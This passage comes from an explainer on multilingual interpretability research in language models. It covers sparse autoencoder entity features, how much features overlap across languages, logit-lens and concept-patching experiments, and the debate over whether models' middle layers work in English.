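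Copying the states of the entire description, instead of only the one at "called", already had a large effect at the halfway point. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because copying all those states is nearly the same as giving the model the description. Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into another prompt and has the model put it into words, performed close to chance in two models and only slightly above it in SmolLM2-1.7B. Someone using only Patchscopes would have concluded that the states contained almost no information about the name.

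The study also compared pairs of descriptions of the same object, with an average word overlap of about 4%. Cárdenas Piepereit averaged the models' states over each description and ranked all 200 second descriptions by their similarity to each first one. Averaged over the middle layers, the score for the matching description was 0.70 in Qwen2-0.5B, 0.84 in SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.86 in Phi-3-mini. The models' starting vectors, which contain no information from context, gave only 0.26 to 0.33. Two descriptions of the same object evidently lead to similar states even when they share no name and hardly any words.

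Sometimes a model failed to name an object but could still pick out its description from four options. This happened with 65 objects in Qwen2-0.5B, 33 in SmolLM2-1.7B and 39 in Phi-3-mini. The states for these objects resembled the right name about as much as the states for comparable objects that the model could name. However, with only 15 to 34 matched pairs per model, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Copying the states of the unnamed objects' descriptions raised the probability of the name less than it did for the objects the model could name. The states of unnamed objects therefore seem to contain some information about the name, but the model can use less of it.

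Whether the same holds for countries, people and organizations is an open question. Any hammock fits the description of a hammock, while "the country between Canada and Mexico" fits only one country. A large model is also trained on far more text about the United States than a small one is about hammocks, which should make the country easier to recognize from a description. The same method would apply, with "the country between the United States and Guatemala" as the similar description that the model's internal state must distinguish from the original.

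## Features that respond to the same thing in many languages

One way to test whether a model connects "美国" with "the United States" is to split its hidden states into features and check which respond in several languages. Researchers have found many such features, but most of the evidence concerns common words, grammar or math problems. The best-known example for a named entity is a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

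### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The largest had about 34 million features, of which about 12 million ever became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. An autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum:

hidden state ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

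Here *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is that feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature responds. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To test it in other languages, the researchers took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In all six sentences, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

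Shared spelling can't explain the result for these six sentences. The Russian, Chinese and Vietnamese names translate "golden gate", while the Greek name imitates the sound of the English words. The Japanese and Korean sentences each give both kinds of name.

However, the sentences also describe the bridge. The Chinese one calls it a suspension bridge in San Francisco, California, so a feature that recognized only this description might also come first. A stricter test would put each name into a sentence that could be about any bridge, such as "We drove across [name] in the rain", and compare the results with those for another bridge's name.

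Templeton and colleagues also fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature can affect what the model writes, at least at activations far above its usual range.

### People and countries

The same autoencoders contain features for many famous people. The text that most strongly activates the Margaret Thatcher feature includes "Margaret Thatcher", "Thatcher" and "Baroness Thatcher", and for the Abraham Lincoln feature it includes "Abe Lincoln". These are easy aliases because they all contain the surname.

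There are also features for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland. Many country features respond to descriptions of the country as well as to its name. One of the strongest examples for Belgium is from a chat where someone calls it a "weird small country" and mentions waffles and fries. Anthropic says in its announcement of the study that entity features respond to an entity's "name or description in many languages". The paper shows this in detail for the bridge, but its examples for Rwanda, Belgium and Iceland are in English.

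A feature may also respond most strongly somewhere other than at the name. One feature for California was most active on the text that followed the word "California". Someone who measured the feature only at the last token of the name would underestimate how strongly it responds.

### One entity, several features

At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features responded to:

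1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including German ones such as "Königin-Luise-Brücke"
5. names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

At least three of these respond in more than one language, but only the first identifies the bridge. A Russian sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge would probably also activate the second and fourth. So two names in different languages can share several features simply because they name the same kind of thing.

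The number of features for one entity also depends on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest of the three, with about 1 million features, had one for San Francisco. The 4-million version had two in its place, and the 34-million version had eleven narrower ones.

Features can also be broken down. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a second autoencoder, trained on the directions of 49,152 features from GPT-2. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, and "German". The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions. The rest may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists.

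Some entities have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training text. In the largest autoencoder, a concept had a 50% chance of having one if it occurred slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. The United States is mentioned far more often than this, but a minor official may be mentioned less. The model may still represent an entity without its own feature through a combination of other features. In the paper's example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

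Even when a feature exists, looking at the most active features may not reveal it. To name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model had to connect Bryant to California. Turning off the California feature had the second-largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", but the feature ranked 97th by activation.

### What a feature's label leaves out

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, which may be a small share of all the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (clearly about it). Strong activations got high ratings, but critics of the label pointed out that the median text that activated the feature had nothing to do with the bridge.

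Templeton and colleagues had already argued in the paper that the strongest activations have the most effect on what the model does. They also found that setting very weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder much less accurate. Some weak activations are still related to the feature's label. For example, the bridge feature responds weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco.

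A feature's label can be a good guide to its strong activations and a poor guide to its weak ones. Suppose that a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" has an activation of 1 on 900 unrelated texts and 50 on 100 texts about the bridge. Then 90% of the texts that activate it are unrelated, but the texts about the bridge account for 5,000 of the 5,900 total activation, or 85%. An inspector could ignore everything below a threshold, but a threshold chosen on English text might exclude a real but weaker response to "金門大橋", the bridge's Chinese name.

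A feature can also stay inactive when its subject is present. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took texts that activated a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth.

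Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain the misses. People judged 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that activated the feature. Larger autoencoders missed more on average. The researchers left out most of this autoencoder's features because those features were too rare or failed on shortened versions of their own examples, so the figures may not be typical. Still, a feature labeled "United States" could miss some mentions of the country even in English.

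### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The most detailed study of a multilingual computation used a common word rather than a name. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese. The same study traced how the model got from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The network that stood in for the model's feed-forward steps, called a cross-layer transcoder, had 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then pruned it to the most important ones. The three graphs showed much the same process:

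1. Features for smallness respond to the word for "small".
2. Features for opposites respond to the question, and together these lead to features for largeness.
3. Other features track the language of the text, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French.
4. The features for largeness and for the language together produce the right word.

The researchers grouped 27 features into the parts of the graphs that they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to survive pruning in all three graphs. A feature that responds to a concept in three languages may therefore matter much more in one of them. The 27 are not a random sample of the model's features, so 20 out of 27 doesn't mean that the model shares 74% of its features across languages.

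The researchers then swapped each part of the computation separately:

| What they changed | Where | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" to "synonym" | Last token, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" to "hot" | The word for "small", early features | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| The language | Last token, first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

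The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is better evidence of sharing than the counts, because the model used the English features to produce a correct answer in another language. However, the synonym features needed about six times their normal activation, and the answer started to change at about four times in all three languages. Such strong changes show what the features can do, but not how much the model normally relies on them.

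English still had an advantage. The multilingual features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the French or Chinese one, and output in other languages depended more on features for producing words in those languages. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output, a result that bears on the debate over whether models work in English internally.

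The method takes the model's attention as given and doesn't explain it, although the step from "opposite" to "large" depended partly on a change in attention. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases for the paper.

The swap of Texas for California in the same study involved named entities, but only in English. Combining the two experiments would test whether entity features work across languages. A researcher could insert the California features from an English prompt into the French or Chinese version of the question about Dallas and see whether the model answers with that language's name for Sacramento.

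### Counting shared features

To go beyond single prompts, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features became active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of features, then

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features, its French translation activates 80, and 60 features are active in both. Together the two texts activate 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 different features, so the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. If an unrelated French paragraph also activates 80 features but shares only 20 with the English one, the overlap is 20/160, or about 0.13. The comparison with unrelated text is needed because some features respond to almost any text.

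The measure also depends on how many features each language activates. If a Chinese translation activated only 50 features, all of them among the 100 that the English text activated, the overlap would again be 0.5.

The researchers applied the measure to paragraphs on many topics in English, French and Chinese. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either of the other languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

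Overlap also rises with the length of the text, which could be a flaw in the measure if longer texts activate more irrelevant features. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested this by comparing the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs were translations of each other, but less when they were unrelated. This preliminary result suggests that the model forms a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. If so, a name at the start of a text may share fewer features with its translation than the same name several sentences later.

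Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar peak in the middle layers of small models they trained. They scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across five languages, divided by log 5, so a feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores about 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. The average score peaked in the middle layers whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. The peak also appeared in a model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese without English. A four-layer model showed no peak, perhaps because it was too shallow. The examples they traced in detail used prepositions, seasons and weekdays, so they don't show whether the same holds for the names of countries.

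### Shared grammar and a model for 70 languages

Grammatical features provide some of the best evidence of sharing, because researchers can check them in many languages at once. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied features such as past tense and plural number in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each concept and language, they trained a probe and found the 32 features that most affected its decision. They compared these sets across 23 languages with the same overlap measure and found overlaps of up to 50%, or about 21 of the 32 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

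Removing every feature that was in the top set for at least two languages lowered the average score of Llama-3-8B's probes to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small number of features accounted for most of the drop. The researchers could also change the tense, gender or number of the model's translations by altering these features. But a plural feature is useful in a large share of sentences, while a feature for Rwanda is useful in very few, so there is more reason for a model to share the plural feature across languages.

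A broader count comes from Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters that Cohere Labs built for more than 70 languages. For Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, researchers trained autoencoders at layer 28 of 36 and sorted their features by how each one's activity was spread across 61 languages. In the main version of the model, they classified the 16,384 features as follows:

| Type of feature | Share |
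|---|---|
| Active across many scripts | 76% |
| Mostly in one script | 6% |
| Mostly in one language | 1.4% |
| Mixed | 16% |

The 76% is probably too high. About 140 features were active per token when the researchers counted them, compared with 64 during training, and some of the additional, weakly active features responded to nearly everything. A feature can also be active in 61 languages without responding to the same thing in each. One feature did respond to words like "first" and "second" in six scripts, but the researchers checked only a few by hand.

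The count of language-specific features is also unreliable, because the model activated about 645 features per token in Irish but only 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. Before the researchers corrected for this, Irish accounted for 752 of the 941 features that seemed language-specific. After the correction, it still accounted for 93 of the remaining 226. Such differences would also distort the overlap measure. If one text activated 645 features and its translation 90, the overlap could not exceed 90/645, or about 0.14.

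This study used news-like sentences and their translations, so the same people and places appear in every language. Some features in the largest group could therefore be entity features, but the study didn't separate them from features for grammar or punctuation.

The text used to train an autoencoder also affects how many shared features it finds. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English learn mostly what is common in English and represent connections between languages weakly. Brinkmann and colleagues still found many shared features using autoencoders trained mainly on English text. But if no feature responds to both "the United States" and "美国", the reason may be that the autoencoder was trained on too little Chinese text.

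### Shared features that are not interchangeable

Even if a feature is active in two languages, its activation in one may not work in the other. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on math problems that a model had solved correctly in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The procedure was:

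1. Take the model's states at matching distances from the end of two solutions to the same problem, one in each language.
2. Find the features that are active in both.
3. Replace their activations in one solution with those from the other, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Measure how much the model's predictions for the next token change.

The share of active features that two languages had in common varied widely across the five models. It was about 90% at every layer tested in Gemma-3-4B, compared with about 5% in Llama-3.2-3B. In the two Qwen3 models, it rose from about 15% to more than 50% in later layers.

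More sharing did not make the features more interchangeable. The swap changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases in Gemma, depending on the layer, compared with 9% to 18% in Llama. This comparison is biased against Gemma because the swap replaced about 115 features there and only about 7 in Llama. But even per swapped feature, the change in the predictions was no smaller in Gemma than in Llama.

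Bogdanov and Huang then trained a second kind of autoencoder, which learned to give solutions to the same problem similar features in every language. This raised a measure of geometric similarity, called CKA, at nearly every layer. CKA is high when texts that have similar states in one language also have similar states in the other. If geometric similarity were enough, swaps should have become less disruptive too:

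| Model | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest gains in similarity but improved at fewer than half of its layers. Only the autoencoders had changed, not the models, so a tool used to look for similarity can evidently produce it without revealing anything the model can use. The swapped features did carry some information about the problem, since activations from a different problem were more disruptive in 12 of 14 comparisons.

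The test has weaknesses. A model's Russian and English solutions may take different steps, so positions at the same distance from the end may not correspond to the same point in the argument. The most consistently shared features also marked things like the end of a sentence or the transition to the answer. Testing with an entity's name might give a cleaner result, because the name's last token is easy to match across languages.

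Another comparison suggests caution about CKA. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained 21 models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. CKA was unrelated to how well the models did. BLOOM-560M, a small older model, scored 0.66 on CKA and 0.44 on the tasks, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.63 on CKA and 0.67 on the tasks. A measure of how often a token's five nearest neighbors come from other languages had a correlation of 0.90 with task performance. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to hidden states lying in a narrow cone, which makes unrelated ones look alike.

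A feature can also respond in many languages without having much effect in any. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features in Gemma 2 that start a translation. They found 22 that were active in all four language combinations they used, such as Chinese to Japanese with Chinese instructions. Only one of the 22 consistently improved translations when the researchers doubled its activation and made them worse when they removed it. It also worked in the 19 other combinations they tried.

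Gemma 3 also had 22 such features, and again one stood out. Six others had effects in the expected directions in all four combinations, but these were mostly smaller. A feature that responds to "the United States", "États-Unis" and "美国" would need the same kind of test. Removing it should make the model worse at questions about the country in all three languages, without affecting its answers to questions about Canada.

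## Whether the shared middle layers are English

A model's middle layers contain many features that respond to the same content in several languages. Researchers often describe this as a shared concept space, where the same meaning looks alike whatever language expressed it. They disagree about whether that space is really English. Most models learn mainly from English text, and Lindsey and colleagues described English as the default output of Claude 3.5 Haiku. There are three main views:

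- Models pass through English words. A model reading "美国" turns it into something like "America", works with that, and translates the result back into Chinese at the end.
- Models use concepts that belong to no language but lie nearest to English words. "美国" and "United States" lead to the same concept, which looks English to anyone who converts it into a word.
- Sharing arises without any dominant language. A model trained on equal amounts of Chinese, French and Arabic would also bring "美国" and "États-Unis" together.

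The last two views are compatible. A model might form shared concepts whatever languages it learns, and those concepts might lean toward English only because most of its training text was English.

### From "fleur" to "花" by way of "flower"

An early test came from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They used Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. The main experiment went like this:

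1. Choose Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are a single token in Llama-2 and have a single-token English translation. There were 139.
2. Write a prompt with four French words and their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), and an opening quotation mark where its translation belongs.
3. Apply the logit lens at every layer to the last token of the prompt.
4. Compare the probability of "花", the right answer, with that of "flower", which the prompt never mentions.

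In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability passed it late, rising steeply over the last five layers. The pattern was much the same in all three sizes of Llama-2 and in Mistral-7B, and also when the answer had to be in French, German or Russian.

A translation prompt might encourage a model to translate, so Wendler and colleagues also used fill-in-the-blank questions written entirely in one language. The English word still became probable first. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, though, that word became probable as early as the English one. The researchers suspect tokenization is the reason, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones. If so, English may be less prominent in the middle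 layers of a model whose tokenizer keeps "美国" whole than in those of a model whose tokenizer splits it.

The experiment would not have worked with the tuned lens. Its translators learn to predict the model's final output, so they would have tended to turn "flower" into "花" at every layer.

### Why an English word need not mean English computation

The logit lens can only answer in words, so it has to describe a state in some language even if the state belongs to none. To score a word, it multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in the word's own vector and adds the products. Suppose that a state had just three numbers: one for the idea of a flower, one for the language to write in (positive for Chinese, negative for English) and one for everything else. The two words might have these vectors:

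| | Idea of a flower | Language | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| "花" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

A middle-layer state of (5, 0, 20) is neutral between the languages, but "flower" scores 4.5 and "花" scores 2.0. Converted to probabilities, these scores make "flower" about 12 times as likely. If the last layers change the state to (5, 6, 0), "花" scores 7.4 and "flower" scores 2.1. The model reaches "花" without ever representing the English word or translating it. "flower" scored higher in the middle layers only because its vector lies closer to the idea, which could easily result from training mostly on English.

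The third number is by far the largest in the middle-layer state, and it affects neither score. Wendler and colleagues found something similar in Llama-2-70B. They measured how closely each state aligned with the directions that affect word scores, on a scale where a typical word vector gets 100%. The figure stayed around 20% up to layer 70, including the layers where English dominated, and rose to about 30% in the last ten layers as Chinese became dominant. The logit lens therefore misses most of what the middle layers hold. The researchers concluded that the model works with concepts biased toward English, rather than with English words.

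The measurements fit that conclusion but don't rule out the alternative, because a state that contained the word "flower" and a lot of other information would produce much the same measurements.

This experiment is also limited in what it can show about reading a name, because it applied the logit lens just before the model had to write a Chinese word. If the lens were applied to "美国" in the middle of a sentence, it would mostly show guesses about the next word, such as "government", rather than how the model represents the country.

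### The case for English words

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that the middle layers are more English than Wendler and colleagues allow. They had four models write 720 sentences each, then used the logit lens to check whether an English equivalent of each word appeared. GPT-4o judged which words were equivalent. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English equivalents appeared there for the grammatical words "du" and "le".

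For Chinese, the share of words with an English stage was:

| Model | Share |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya was trained on 23 languages, more than any of the other three models, while Gemma's developers list only English. The order suggests that more varied training reduces the role of English, but the four models also differ in size and design, so this comparison can't establish it. These figures come from the logit lens, so the three-number example applies to them too.

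Their steering experiment is better evidence, because it changes what the model writes. To make a model write about love, for example, one can subtract its state for "hate" from its state for "love" and add the difference *v* to later states:

new state = old state + γ*v*

where γ sets the strength. Schut and colleagues did this for 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Chinese. Steering counted as successful if the sentence contained the target word and was coherent. Differences computed from English text generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language and even compared with differences computed from that language. If the concepts were the same in every language, the researchers argue, all five sources should have worked about equally well.

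Better results with English don't quite show that the shared concept is English. A model that handles English best may produce a cleaner difference from ten English sentences than from ten Dutch ones, even if both differences point to the same neutral concept. The differences from the various languages were fairly similar, although part of each depended on the language.

One of their experiments involved proper names. The models had to give the capitals of countries in English, German, Dutch or French. The researchers blended the states from two languages, for instance

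α × state("hoofdstad van Canada") + (1 − α) × state("capital of Canada"),

and let the model continue from the blend. Accuracy stayed between the figures for the two languages, and mainly the language of the answer changed, with a tendency toward English. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that the languages share a representation of the fact. But each state leads to "Ottawa" on its own, so a blend could do so even if the two had little else in common. "Canada" and "Ottawa" are also spelled the same in Dutch and English. The experiment did not include Chinese.

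Any role English plays probably comes from the training text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) applied the logit lens to models trained mostly on English, English-based models trained further on a second language, and models trained from scratch on other language mixtures. According to Schut and colleagues' summary of the results, two models trained on a lot of Japanese were centered on Japanese.

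### Moving a concept into another language

Concept patching tests sharing without converting states into words. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues introduced it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025). It is a form of activation patching, and Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, explain it with the concepts MILL and SKIRT:

1. Give the model a Spanish-to-English translation prompt that ends with "molino" (mill), and save its states at the last token of that word, from a chosen layer onward.
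2. Do the same with a Polish-to-Russian prompt for the same concept, and average the two sets of states.
3. Give the model an Estonian-to-French prompt that ends with "seelik" (skirt). Normally it would answer "jupe".
4. Overwrite the states at the end of "seelik" with the average.
5. If the concept is shared, the model writes "moulin", the French word for a mill.

Neither source prompt contains any Estonian or French. The average must therefore carry MILL in a form the model can express in French, while the instruction to write French comes from the rest of the prompt. A state that held a specifically Spanish or Polish version of the concept would be unlikely to change the word without also changing the output language. The method also reads the state at the word itself, where one would want to examine "美国".

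However, success would not show that the shared form is neutral. If the model turned both "molino" and the Polish word into "mill", the average would contain "mill", and later layers could translate that into French.

Körner and colleagues tested both averaged states from language pairs without English and states from a prompt in which the model copied an English word. If the shared form were English, the states from the copying prompt should work best. They did when the answer had to be in English, but only early in training, and the averages were not far behind. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, they worked no better than the averages and sometimes worse.

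This counts against the view that models pass through English words, and it seems to conflict with the steering results. But the comparison favors the averages, because each combined at least 30 language pairs, and averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to one prompt. The result also depends on the model. This one was EuroLLM-1.7B, whose training text was at most half English. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on an English collection that contained other languages only by accident, the English states generally did better than the averages. English may be closer to the center in some models than in others.

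### When sharing appears during training

Körner and colleagues ran the patching test on 26 copies of EuroLLM that its developers had saved at different points in its training, using 398 concepts, all nouns. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, since "organ" and "organizer" may start with the same token. The baseline was the model's translation of the same concept without patching.

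For most language pairs, patching did as well as ordinary translation or better from early in training. The first copy had been trained on about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the total. English states and the averages from other languages became useful at about the same time, which suggests that the model did not learn separate concepts for each language and merge them later. In Apertus 8B, which was trained on more than 1,800 languages, patching already worked in the first available copy, after 210 billion tokens, and hardly improved after that.

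The more of a language the model had seen, the better that language connected to the shared concepts. Patching helped most when the answer was in English, less when it was in Chinese (3–4% of the training text) and least when it was in Russian (2–3%). For the last tenth of training, the developers added translations between many languages, instead of mainly to and from English. Ordinary translation then improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. The developers also switched to higher-quality text at the same time, so the new translations may not be the only cause of the improvement.

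Native speakers checked many of the answers by hand, and some of the apparent gains were not better translation. French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without patching, the model wrote "avocado", while the dataset expected "attorney". With patching, it wrote "attorney", because averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity that exists in only a few of them. The model had also copied French "tour" (tower) unchanged, as if it were the English word, and patching made it write "tower". These cases explain only part of the improvement.

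The wrong answers were often close, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". The averages seem to encode the general category even when they fail to identify the specific word. That is a partial success for a common noun, but for a country it could mean writing "Canada" instead of "the United States". Patching was also less reliable for rare words, and it did worse than ordinary translation on the rarest ones from French and Spanish into English. The representation of a little-known official's name may therefore be shared less well across languages than that of "美国".

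### Models that never had a dominant language

The strongest evidence that sharing doesn't need English comes from a 178-million-parameter model that Harrasse and colleagues trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, but no English. Sharing still peaked in the middle layers, 5 and 6 of 12.

Web pages in other languages contain some stray English, but probably not enough to make English the model's internal language. The model could still use one of its own four languages internally, and measuring how evenly its features are active can't rule that out.

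The dominance of one language in the training data still affects how well prompts in other languages activate shared features. Harrasse and colleagues asked their models for the opposite of "men" in each language. In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic prompt did not activate the features for men and women that most of the other languages used, and the model answered incorrectly. When the researchers activated those features artificially, it answered correctly. In the model trained on 50% English, the Arabic prompt activated the features without intervention. Part of the problem is that the tokenizer splits Arabic words into small fragments, so the early layers are still combining fragments into words when they could be processing meaning.

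The same study reports that the overlap between features specific to other languages and those specific to English rises from 77% to 84% as the share of English increases. These figures are hard to interpret because the published definition counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language. Almost no feature could meet that condition for two languages at once.

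### Languages that converge only partly

Sharing in the middle layers is also uneven across languages. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, gave Llama-3-8B the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean and plotted the model's internal state at the end of each question. In the early layers, Japanese and Korean formed groups of their own. They moved toward English in the middle layers and away again in the final layers, but never fully merged with it. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout. Two other models showed the same pattern.

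The researchers then looked for the neurons that move states between languages. They scored each neuron by how much closer its contribution brings a state to a target:

score = average of [cos(*s* + *av*, *c*) − cos(*s*, *c*)]

Here *s* is the state just before the feed-forward step, *a* is the neuron's activity, *v* is the vector it adds, and *c* is the center of the target region. For neurons that lead into the shared space, the target was the average of the states for English sentences and their translations. The method thus assumes that the shared space lies close to English and can't test whether it does.

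For each language, Tezuka and Inoue switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons leading into the shared space, about 0.2% of all neurons. The table shows the effect on factual questions that the model had been answering fairly well. The table's scores measure how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer, with a maximum of 1.

| | Italian | Dutch | Japanese | Korean |
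|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Change without these neurons | −0.49 | −0.41 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Change without 1,000 random neurons | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the neurons are essential for reasoning. The Italian and Dutch results fit that conclusion, but the Korean score barely changed. Normally, an English sentence is more similar to its translation than to an unrelated sentence. Switching off the neurons nearly eliminated this difference for Japanese and Korean, yet the answers in those two languages suffered least. Perhaps the model depends less on closeness to English when it answers Korean questions, or perhaps the neurons found for Italian and Dutch do general work that any language needs. Asking English questions with the same neurons switched off would help distinguish these explanations, because a large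 drop in the score would point to general damage.

### A second language changes English too

If a model simply placed other languages in its existing English space, learning them should not move its English concepts. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 small models that shared a design and a source of English text. Some learned only English, and the others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

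Two separately trained models number their directions differently, so the researchers first rotated one model's states to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each lies along 50 contrasts, such as white versus red or local versus global. The paper's illustration is a wedding dress, which might lie nearer to red in a model that has also learned another language. For a concept with states *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the two models, and a contrast with directions *u*₁ and *u*₂, the disagreement is

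|*x*₁ · *u*₁ − *x*₂ · *u*₂|

Models that differ only in their random starting point also disagree somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models.

The remaining disagreement was above zero in every comparison and, on average, largest in the middle layers. It persisted when both models had seen the same amount of English, when both had trained for the same number of steps, and when they had no English documents in common. The same concept could move toward either end of a contrast, depending on the second language.

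The shift seems modest. Another measure compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbors in the two models. On this measure, the extra disagreement averaged only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as its variation between comparisons. So English concepts moved along the chosen contrasts but mostly kept their neighbors. It's also unclear whether learning a second language specifically caused the shift. A model that learned English and computer code might show a similar one, but the study didn't include such a model for comparison. It also didn't test what the models write.

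Still, the result is more consistent with a space shaped by all of a model's languages than with an English one. But these models were trained on equal amounts of English and the other language, so English representations may move less in a model trained mostly on English.

### What the three views predict for "美国"

Some tests can't distinguish between the views, while others can:

| Test | Models pass through English words | Concepts lie nearest to English | No dominant language needed |
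|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens just before the model writes "美国" | An English name | An English name | Depends on the training languages |
| State for "美国" copied into an Estonian-to-French prompt | "États-Unis" | "États-Unis" | "États-Unis", even in a model that never learned English |
| Chinese questions about the two Georgias | Some confusion | Little confusion | Little confusion |

The last row relies on Chinese having separate names for the country of Georgia ("格鲁吉亚") and the U.S. state ("佐治亚"), while English has one name for both. A model that turned each into the English word "Georgia" should sometimes mix them up, even when the Chinese text is clear. Some mistakes would happen anyway, so the error rate for two places whose English names differ would be a useful baseline.

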